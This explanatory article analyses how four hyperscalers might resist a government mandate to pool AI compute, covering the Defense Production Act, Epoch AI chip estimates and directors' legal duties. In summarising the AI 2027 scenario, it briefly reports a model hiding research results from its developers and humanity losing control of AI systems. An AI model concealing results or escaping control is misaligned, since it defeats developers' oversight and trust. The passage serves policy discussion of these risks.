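# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would resist a mandate to pool AI compute

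## What a compute pooling mandate would ask of the four companies

A compute pooling mandate is a binding US government requirement that companies give a common project the use or ownership of their compute, the processing capacity of AI chips used to train and run AI models. It may or may not also merge the companies' AI laboratories. By early October 2026 the government had issued no such mandate. The idea comes from scenarios, policy papers and opinion columns, and versions range from paid orders for chips to confiscation without compensation.

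Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon and Meta own most of the compute that such a project would use. All four are hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at the largest scale. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP. Because the chips in these clusters differ, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI processor) that would have the same computing power.

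Frontier labs train the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs that rent much of their compute from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are part of larger firms. An independent lab that lost its compute would lose its business. A hyperscaler also earns money from search, advertising, retail or hosting other companies' software, and has to keep those services running. Many proposals for government control are aimed at the labs, but the hyperscalers own most of the chips.

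### Why anyone would want to pool compute

One argument for a common project is national security. In "The Project", part of a 2024 essay, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected the government to commit fully. Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

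A second argument concerns time for safety work, and its fullest account is fictional. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters released in April 2025, follows an invented American lab, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, OpenBrain finds in late 2027 that its best model has been hiding research results from its developers. The company shuts the model down and trains a safer replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old model, and OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over DeepCent. It regains the lead with more compute. The government steps in and raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 percent to 50 percent, while DeepCent's stays at 10 percent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a safer model that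 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. The forecasters call these multipliers highly uncertain.

Pooled compute gives a cautious project more room for safety work, but it would also speed up a reckless one, so the reasoning holds only if the people in charge use their lead for safety work. In the scenario, a committee decides to do so by a vote of six to four. In the other ending, the same committee votes six to four the other way, OpenBrain keeps using the suspect model, and humanity loses control of its AI systems.

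The third reason is security. A thief can copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Hastings-Woodhouse cites work by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing weights. Gladstone AI, an American firm, argues in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that US AI infrastructure depends on Chinese factories for key data center components, and that an adversary could compromise many of these components for espionage or sabotage. A single project in a few guarded places would be easier to protect than a dozen competing ones, but it would also be a bigger target. When the fictional Chinese government concentrates its compute in one zone, security there improves quickly, but the zone becomes a single point of failure, and its managers have to slow down to guard against that.

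### Five demands, in rough order of severity

Most of these writers turn to the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials and services for national defense. How far courts would let it apply to data centers is disputed. The demands below become progressively heavier for a company.

| Demand | What the company must do | What it keeps |
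|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Fill the government's order before those of other customers | Its chips, its lab and the payment |
| Allocation | Share out scarce capacity as the government directs | Ownership, and whatever capacity remains |
| Forced sale | Transfer chips or data centers to one lab | The price, and its other businesses |
| Merger of labs | Put its AI staff and models into a common project | Its other businesses, perhaps a say in the project |
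| Public ownership | Give the state shares in the firm, or the whole firm | Whatever stake and compensation the state allows |

**Priority order.** Joel Dodge proposed the mildest version of the mandate in a 2024 white paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* proposes that the president acquire GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, for a public cloud. One part of the act would let the president buy the chips, and another would put the government's order ahead of other customers' orders. The order would go to chipmakers, so it would affect the four companies as customers by delaying their own deliveries. Dodge concedes that the purchases could displace other important private uses in the near term.

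His plan is also small. He puts the cap on the DPA's standing fund at $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation, and estimates that it would buy thousands of H100s. The $750 million is about 0.1 percent of what Carnegie expects the big technology companies to spend on compute in 2026. To acquire half of the industry's chips, the government would need either a very large appropriation from Congress or a way to pay less than market prices.

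A government could also build its own cluster. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates a 7.4-gigawatt cluster for a national project. Epoch found that the roughly 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027 would be enough to run it. It also found that the installed power might cost about $8 billion, with Defense Production Act orders used to move the equipment up the queue. Such a project would compete with the hyperscalers for chips and turbines, but it would not take anything they already own.

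Under **allocation**, the government would decide who may use existing capacity. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the president's authority under the act to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defense. She suggests that a president could use it to monopolize the compute that large training runs need, which would amount to a ban on frontier training outside the government's project. She adds that the feasibility of this is "contested", especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The companies would keep their owners, though the result might look much like nationalization. The effect on a company would depend on the share allocated. It could absorb an allocation of a tenth of its AI capacity by making some customers wait, but an allocation of every large cluster would end its frontier research.

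*AI 2027* describes a forced sale. In November 2027 the president invokes the Defense Production Act against the five strongest American companies trailing OpenBrain. The order in effect ends their work on AGI, and the government then moves to "sell most of their compute" to OpenBrain. American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI compute in the scenario, but only 50 percent ends up in the project. The rest sits in small clusters, runs critical applications, or would take too long to bring up to the required security standard.

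**Merger of labs.** The sale in *AI 2027* comes with a merger. The leaders of the trailing companies and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and its oversight committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Such a merger would end an independent lab as a firm, while each of the four companies would lose only a division, though an important one. The table's order can therefore reverse for a hyperscaler, which might give up its lab more easily than its data centers.

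**Public ownership.** Vermont senator Bernie Sanders had put this demand on the political agenda by early June 2026. In *AI is a Public Resource* (2026), he announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock to a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The government would get voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions, according to *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason. Sanders names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI "and other companies", which may or may not include Alphabet or Meta.

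Two calls for full nationalization followed, on different grounds. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an August essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, proposes a takeover if the labs fail commercially. It argues that they have only a short time to earn back what a model costs, that the best models are nearly interchangeable, and that Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away. That reasoning fits companies that depend on investors' money, but it applies much less to the four, which have other profits. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants seizure whether or not the companies fail, and made the case in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on the news site Zeteo on October 30. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because they were thinking of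 the large sums that France paid for its nationalizations of the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he answered that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it", and proposed using the DPA to seize the companies.

The difference in compensation between Ackerman and the French precedent predicts resistance better than the word "nationalization" does. A board offered full price can defend the sale to its shareholders, but a board offered nothing has strong reason to fight and little to lose by it.

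Governments rarely start at the top of this scale. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects governments to gain control through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, compute allocation and national security vetoes. The Trump administration, for example, converted grants into a stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it unusual power over the company's operations. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its stock.

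Officials can also ask for compute without invoking any law. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Claude Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seem to have feared misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and they also worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both more customers and the government. The concern about compute is also the reasoning behind a priority order. That same year, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Sanders's bill and the equity talks concern shares, and neither would transfer chips between owners.

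### What the scenarios assume about the companies

*AI 2027* is unusual in dealing directly with resistance, mostly in its footnotes. In the scenario, the White House first draws up a plan to take the trailing companies' data centers in August 2027. The AI Futures Project remarks that carrying it out would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and that the government might instead win their cooperation by bringing them in. By November it has done so. The executives want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree to support what the forecasters call soft nationalization in return for concessions, above all a place in the project.

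Another footnote lists the forms this cooperation takes. The companies file no lawsuits and accept "token payments" for their compute instead of holding out for enormous sums. Their leaders and many of their employees get positions in the new structure. The forecasters state that this cooperation makes the sale politically and legally possible, so the scenario is not evidence that a mandate would work against companies that refused.

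The head of an independent lab who believes that superintelligence is months away could well value a seat on the committee that controls it more than any price for the chips. The chief executive of a listed company could feel the same, but the company owns the chips. Under the scenario's bargain, the executive gets the seat and the shareholders get the token payment. The forecasters do not discuss this conflict, which would be sharpest at the four companies because their shareholders own so much besides an AI lab.

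AI 2027 says little about the cloud companies that host the AI labs. A footnote mentions that OpenBrain has its original 20 percent of world compute "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider". A real order would probably put one or more of the four companies on the buying side, as host to the favored lab, and others among the sellers. The host would probably resist less than the rest.

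The political climate in the story also helps the president. By the time he negotiates, a whistleblower has exposed the misbehaving model, voters name AI as the country's biggest problem, and the administration is frightened. A president who tried this in a calmer year would have less to threaten the companies with, and the executives would have less reason to believe their labs were about to become worthless.

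The other proposals mostly address different questions. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a centralized project and asks how to make it safe, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. Dodge asks what the statute allows. Ackerman expects a fight, since he calls nationalization a question of sovereignty that "the people must win".

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended a plan called *AI 2040*, or Plan A. It goes in nearly the opposite direction from the group's earlier scenario, whose slowdown ending the group had never recommended. Under Plan A, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a co-author of *AI 2027*, the United States and China would locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them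 into licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. Existing companies would continue to train and sell models, but hyperscalers would no longer decide where their chips are kept or who monitors them.

The summary of *AI 2040* assumes that America makes only good choices while everyone outside America follows their own interests. An American company that fights the plan in court fits neither group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, does expect some friction. He told the Washington Post that the companies would not like the plan's transparency demands, as the Croatian site tportal reported in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. One reader commenting on the launch post made the opposite complaint, asking why the government does not simply take over the AI companies, given the Defense Production Act and strong political motives.

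### The case against central control

Adam Thierer sets out the main objection in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He groups "hard" nationalization (outright state ownership) with "soft" nationalization (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships) because both treat AI as too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that in a market, people learn which ideas work because firms try different products and technical approaches, most of which fail. Once the state is a co-owner, officials have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop before anyone knows which will succeed. He would address the real concerns with broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation.

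The argument is strongest against a merger, which replaces several research programs with one. If the merged lab has chosen the wrong method, nobody else has the compute to show it. The argument applies much less to a priority order, which leaves every lab in business. Supporters of pooling dispute the premise because they think competition in this industry mostly discourages labs from stopping to check their work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders want to keep a model that their own safety team distrusts because a rival is two months behind. The two sides therefore disagree about whether rivalry between labs mainly produces better methods or mainly punishes caution. Plan A tries to preserve both competition and caution by putting many companies under a shared speed limit, but it requires an agreement with China.

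Reason also argues from history that a lab that looks unbeatable today could fade. In the 2010s, critics thought Facebook would stay dominant unless Washington intervened, but teenagers left for other services. This argument is stronger against fears of a lasting monopoly than against fears of what a leading lab might do in the next six months.

Some of the most serious objections come from writers who worry about AI safety. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralized project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo, and she proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to stop new training runs. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the merger puts so much capability into one organization that a few of its leaders fantasize about taking over the world, which they could have done by training the systems to be secretly loyal to them.

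If a mandate came, the four companies would probably publicly make Thierer's argument to investors and Republicans, and warn everyone else about concentrated power. They would find it awkward to press that warning very far, since they already own most of the compute and so hold concentrated power themselves.

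## Working out what each company holds and stands to lose

A company's reason to resist depends on what an order would take from it. Measuring that requires knowing how many chips the company owns, what it uses them for, and what revenue it would lose without them. The four companies publish little about their chips, so outsiders infer most of this from sales figures and scattered remarks to investors.

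### Counting the chips

Epoch AI, the research group that estimated the size of a possible national cluster, maintains public estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. It infers total sales from chipmakers' revenue, average prices, and estimates by analysts and journalists, then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia made most of them, and it tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers, usually about half. Financial analysts estimate each customer's part of that share. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Alphabet.

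Epoch then compares these shares with each company's capital spending, the money it puts into buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept buying 11 percent of Nvidia's data center output through 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget while Meta was quickly expanding its AI work. Epoch considers that unlikely, so it raises Meta's share to about 13 percent. It keeps Microsoft at 21 percent and puts Amazon and Google at about 9 percent each. Finally, it converts revenue into numbers of chips, with a small adjustment because the largest buyers pay lower prices. The chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to assign, since Epoch credits them to the company that designed them.

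Epoch AI found that the four companies and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

When the data first came out, an Epoch AI newsletter post put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds". On April 15, nine days after the launch, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other". The correction cut the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. It probably accounts for most of the gap between two-thirds and 70 percent, since 14 million is two-thirds of 21 million and 70 percent of 20 million. Epoch AI's figures just above 60 percent refer to the start of 2024.

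These are all shares of the world's compute, but a president has the firmest authority over chips in the United States. The ownership data do not record where the chips are. According to a separate dataset that Epoch AI built from customs records, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The 72 percent describes location, and its closeness to the five companies' 71 percent share of ownership is a coincidence. If, for illustration, the five companies keep 80 percent of their chips in the United States, those chips would make up 57 percent of the world's compute and about 79 percent of the American total.

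The count also stops at the end of 2025, so it will soon be out of date. Epoch's Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found 2.6-fold growth over the latest year. At either rate, chips sold during 2026 will make up at least three-fifths of the world's stock by December, so the owners' shares could shift a good deal. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gives newer Epoch figures. In July 2026 more than 60 large data centers, some still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million but does not update the shares by owner.

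A single disclosure can change these estimates substantially. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its figure for Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designed, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own number. Epoch also assigns ownership informally. It warns that some chips it credits to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors, as will be the case at Meta's planned Hyperion data center, and that others serve as collateral for loans. A government that wanted those chips would have to deal with lenders and co-owners as well as the company.

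### Who uses the chips

Not every chip counts as training capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold.

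Chips take time to install, so fewer are running than have been sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five labs' share is 38 percent in the first case and about half in the second. Epoch's best guess is that the share was under half. The other chips ran smaller developers' models, open models that anyone can download, and AI for pictures, biology, robotics and recommendations.

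Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch estimates that about 3.4 million of the 5 million were running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine learning compute served Google Cloud, its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35 percent of that half, mostly to run Google's Gemini models for business customers, and 57 percent of the other half, which comes to 46 percent of the running chips.

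Meta's fleet was about 2.3 million, of which some 1.7 million were operating. Roughly half of those ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements shown on Facebook and Instagram. The evidence for that share is thin, consisting mainly of off-hand remarks by analysts on a podcast, an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Meta's statement that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch's researchers call their range rough and "vibe-sy".

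Labs also use their own chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If DeepMind did the same, Google used about 0.8 million H100-equivalents for research and training, or 16 percent of what it owned. SemiAnalysis thought DeepMind's training took roughly 40 percent of Google's capacity, which would bring the figure closer to 1.4 million.

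Many of the remaining chips could train models if they sat in large enough clusters and their owner stopped using them for other work. Meta would then lose advertising revenue, and a cloud company would lose a customer's contract.

### Why one chip cannot always replace another

About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own tensor processing units (TPUs), according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, although Amazon also uses its own Trainium chips, and AMD supplies about a fifth of Meta's compute.

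The H100-equivalent does not capture these differences. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision calculations) a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do. By this measure, a TPUv7, a recent Google chip, equals about 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores memory, the speed of the links between chips, and software quality. Epoch says it is most accurate for training, where raw calculation is usually the bottleneck.

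The ranking changes for inference. Li's estimate uses an index of how many AI agents a chip can serve at once when each has a long document or conversation in memory. According to the breakdown in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips had 50 percent of the world's peak compute by mid-2026 but about 73 percent of its capacity for running agents. The index is a calculation about hardware, and in a test with one real model the newest Blackwell systems reached about half the predicted speed. Still, a government that wanted large numbers of AI agents doing research would probably want Blackwell chips first, which would put more pressure on Microsoft and Meta than a ranking by H100-equivalents suggests.

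What each company could lose also depends on which lab the project is built around. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, while Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. A project built around Anthropic could use Google's and Amazon's chips almost immediately. One built around OpenAI would first have to adapt its software, so Google's TPUs might be safer from seizure in the meantime. But if the government wanted to stop rival training runs, it could seize the TPUs and leave them idle.

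### What each company would lose

Capital spending is the most current measure of the companies' commitment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of late October, the four expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from a little over $640 billion in their January forecasts. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026), using its own measure of hyperscaler spending, projects over $1 trillion for 2027. These sums pay for much more than AI chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's products accounted for about 30 percent of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024, and a large minority of Amazon's goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

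| Company | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Its own lab | Outside labs it supplies | Capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About 5 million | Google DeepMind, at the frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Roughly 3 to 3.5 million | Smaller and less advanced | OpenAI, Anthropic | $170 billion |
| Amazon | Roughly 2 to 2.5 million | Smaller and less advanced | Anthropic, OpenAI | $220 billion |
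| Meta | About 2.3 million | Meta Superintelligence Labs | None | $135–145 billion |

The compute figures for Microsoft and Amazon are rougher than those for Alphabet and Meta. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Microsoft's 21 percent share comes to about 2.7 million. Amazon's share is a little over 1 million, and its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips add about 0.9 million. Both estimates are probably low, because large buyers get more chips for their money and Microsoft also buys from AMD. Subtracting Alphabet and Meta from the five hyperscalers' total of about 14 million leaves nearly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so the table rounds the Microsoft and Amazon figures up.

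**Alphabet** has the most to lose. A merger of labs would take DeepMind from it, and an order to pool chips would cover its fleet, the largest in the world. In the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet had revenue of $109.9 billion, $20 billion of it from Google Cloud, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Search and advertising brought in most of the rest, and they depend on AI. Recommender systems choose the advertisements, and DeepMind's models write the summaries that now appear in search results. In 2023, Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the existence of the search business. Without DeepMind, Alphabet would have to get the models for its main product from somebody else, possibly the government's project, which would worry its managers more than losing a research budget.

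Alphabet also has protection that the others lack. It rents chips to Anthropic and owned about 14 percent of it, according to court documents from early 2025. It rents to Meta under a six-year, $10 billion contract, and OpenAI became a customer in 2025. If the government paid for compute and left DeepMind alone, Alphabet could do quite well.

**Microsoft** would give up little in a merger of labs, since its own lab matters less to it than its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company, before the funding rounds of 2026. Microsoft's AI products were bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year in early 2026, about 11 percent of the company's total. Much of that revenue depends on the right to sell OpenAI's models. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI from the OpenAI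 models it hosts. If a government project absorbed OpenAI, Microsoft would probably care most about whether it could still sell the models, and it would probably give up a lot of compute to keep that right. Anthropic is another customer, having committed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft also depends on chips owned by other companies. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because of delays in capacity from third parties. One such supplier is CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 45 percent of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, so an order addressed to CoreWeave would also affect Microsoft's customers.

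**Amazon** comes closest of the four to only renting its compute to others. Its cloud business, AWS, took in $37.6 billion in the first quarter, about a fifth of the company's revenue. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 Amazon had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at a campus in Indiana, and that Anthropic was their only or main user. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, mainly with Amazon and Google. Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024.

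That closeness puts Amazon at risk. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, and if half of Anthropic's capacity was Trainium2 chips, it was using about 58 percent of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. If the government shut down Anthropic's frontier work and gave the job to a lab that runs on Nvidia chips, Amazon would keep its Trainium chips but lose the customer that had learned to use them. The contract Amazon signed with OpenAI in February 2026 gives it some protection.

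**Meta** doesn't back an outside lab or run a cloud business, although Epoch thinks it may start selling some of its capacity. Its revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter, and its chips earn money indirectly by helping it choose which ads to show. It also rents compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, a smaller cloud company, so an order to any of them could reduce the compute available to Meta. A merger would take Meta's lab and give it nothing like rent in return.

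Some Meta investors might not mind a government buying the company's chips at a fair price, since that would relieve them of a bet they dislike. Meta's shares fell about 10 percent when it raised its spending forecast in the spring, and City AM attributed the fall to the lack of cloud revenue to show for the money. Investors' opinions count for less at Meta than they would elsewhere because the founder controls the votes, as the next section discusses.

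If Alphabet and Meta were each ordered to give up half of their running chips, they would lose about as many as their AI labs use. Each could comply by closing its lab, without cutting into its advertising business. Microsoft and Amazon have no large lab to close, so they would have to take most of the chips from customers, who have contracts and could sue or leave.

### Who gains depends on the lab the government picks

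Renting chips to the project helps a company only if the rent is decent. The predictions below assume that the government pays close to market prices for compute, and a worked estimate later on gives what the chips would earn on the rental market. How much each company stands to lose also depends on which lab leads the project.

| Project built around | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
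| OpenAI | Loses DeepMind, earns some rent | Main landlord and part-owner | Landlord under a newer contract | Loses its lab |
| Anthropic | Landlord and part-owner, loses DeepMind | Earns some rent, its OpenAI stake loses value | Main landlord and part-owner | Loses its lab |
| Google DeepMind | Host, and its chips suit the project | Its OpenAI stake loses value | Its Anthropic stake loses value | Loses its lab |
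| A new government lab | Loses DeepMind, earns rent | Earns rent, its OpenAI stake loses value | Earns rent, its Anthropic stake loses value | Loses its lab |

Meta is in the same position in every row, so it is the most likely to oppose a mandate whatever form it takes. Microsoft and Amazon have the most reason to find out who has been chosen before deciding how hard to fight. Alphabet could be the government's strongest opponent or its main contractor, so it is the hardest of the four to predict.

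A stake in the winning lab may also be worth less than it looks. If Sanders's tax gave the government half of OpenAI's shares and reduced every other holder's stake in proportion, Microsoft's 27 percent would become about 13.5 percent. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore lose billions under a bill that doesn't name them. Pooling compute might suit them even if the terms for the lab did not.

The four companies own mostly the same kind of asset and would use many of the same public arguments, but they are not a bloc. They rent to one another, buy from one another's suppliers and back rival labs.

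### The GAIN AI Act and the place at the front of the line

In October 2025 the Senate attached the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed it, arguing that American customers faced no shortage and that the rule would restrict competition. Microsoft supported it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November that people at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic also supported it. Meta and Google took no public position. Congress left the act out of the final defense bill in December.

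In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon backed a bill that would have told a private company whom to serve first. Their cloud customers wanted more chips than they could get, and the bill would have given the two companies priority. A priority order would instead put the government ahead of the hyperscalers. Their support for the bill suggests that they object less to government allocation itself than to allocation that puts them at a disadvantage. This is only modest evidence, because the burden of the bill would have fallen on Nvidia and its foreign buyers rather than on them.

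Google and Meta's silence is harder to explain. Google gets most of its compute from its own TPUs, so it had less need for a place in line for Nvidia's chips. But Meta buys far more from Nvidia than Google does, and it also stayed silent.

Nvidia might well end up on the opposite side from the hyperscalers in a fight over pooling. If the government took the hyperscalers' chips, they would need to order replacements from Nvidia. If the government instead put its own orders first and held down the price, Nvidia would have the same complaint as in 2025, and this time Microsoft and Amazon would probably share it.

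## Judging what boards, founders and shareholders would allow

How hard a company resists depends on what it stands to lose and on who controls it. Shareholders elect the directors who run a listed company, but some founders hold enough votes to decide the election alone. Corporate law regulates how directors reach a decision much more closely than what they decide, and it usually leaves them free to comply with a mandate, sue, or do both at once. People who expect fierce resistance often argue that directors' duties to shareholders would make it illegal to give up billions of dollars' worth of chips without contesting the mandate, but this is mostly wrong.

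### What directors owe

The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were Delaware corporations in their 2025 filings, while Microsoft is a Washington corporation. Washington judges often look to Delaware decisions but do not have to follow them, so the Delaware rules are a good but not certain guide to Microsoft's position.

Directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests (the duty of loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who decide in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly. The main exception is waste, a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would make it.

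Directors rarely have to pay damages for carelessness alone. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after about two hours' discussion and without reading the agreement. The next year, Delaware's legislature let companies adopt charter provisions that protect directors from such damages, and most large companies did so. Shareholders seeking damages from directors therefore usually have to prove disloyalty or bad faith.

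Courts scrutinize a sale of control more closely. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), a board that has decided to sell the company must seek the best price reasonably available. A pooling mandate would seldom trigger this duty, because a company that sells chips or a laboratory keeps the same owners. A government purchase of most of Microsoft's shares would be a sale of control, but *Revlon* would govern the price only once the board had chosen to sell, and the board could still refuse.

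Shareholders must approve a sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Delaware requires a majority of the outstanding voting shares, while Washington requires two-thirds unless the company's articles lower the threshold to a majority. In 1974 a Delaware court let the Signal Companies sell their oil business, which made up 26 percent of the group's assets and about 15 percent of its revenue, without a vote. In 1981 another Delaware judge required a vote on the sale of a subsidiary that accounted for about half of its parent's assets and profits. Google Cloud brings in about 18 percent of Alphabet's revenue, so the board could probably sell half of the company's chips without a vote. Amazon would come closer to needing one if it sold all of AWS, which earns more than half of its operating profit. An outright seizure would probably not need a vote, since the company would not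 be selling anything.

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to keep the company within the law, under *Caremark* (1996) and the decisions that followed it. A director who knowingly has the company break the law acts in bad faith, however profitable the breach, and no charter can excuse this. A board therefore may not defy an order it knows to be valid or sign a deal it knows to be illegal. Neither prohibition applies where the law is honestly uncertain, as much of it would be under a mandate.

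### A paid order, a doubtful demand and a polite request

If the president issued a priority order for a tenth of Amazon's AI capacity, at the market price and with clear authority, the directors would comply. Willful refusal would be a crime under the DPA, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would be trivial for Amazon, but refusal would also breach the directors' duties under the *Caremark* decisions. Delaware's corporate statute expressly allows companies to do lawful business that the board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority". The directors could still dispute the price or scope in court, but whether to do so would be a business judgment.

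If the board did not want to sue, a shareholder who did would have to bring a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a case about Facebook, set the Delaware test for futility. At least half of the directors must have gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who does. Shareholders would struggle to show any of this about directors who had filled a lawful, paid order.

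Suppose the government claimed half of the company's large clusters under a reading of the DPA that no court had tested. The directors could refuse and ask a judge for protection, negotiate, or comply under protest and sue. Their duties would mostly affect how they made the decision. They would need legal advice on the government's authority and an estimate of what each option would cost. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on such advice, so a board could defend either refusal or compliance. It would have the most trouble defending a decision to hand over the chips and waive the company's claims without asking whether the government had the power to take the chips. Most boards would probably comply under protest and sue, because that avoids prosecution and preserves the company's claim for payment.

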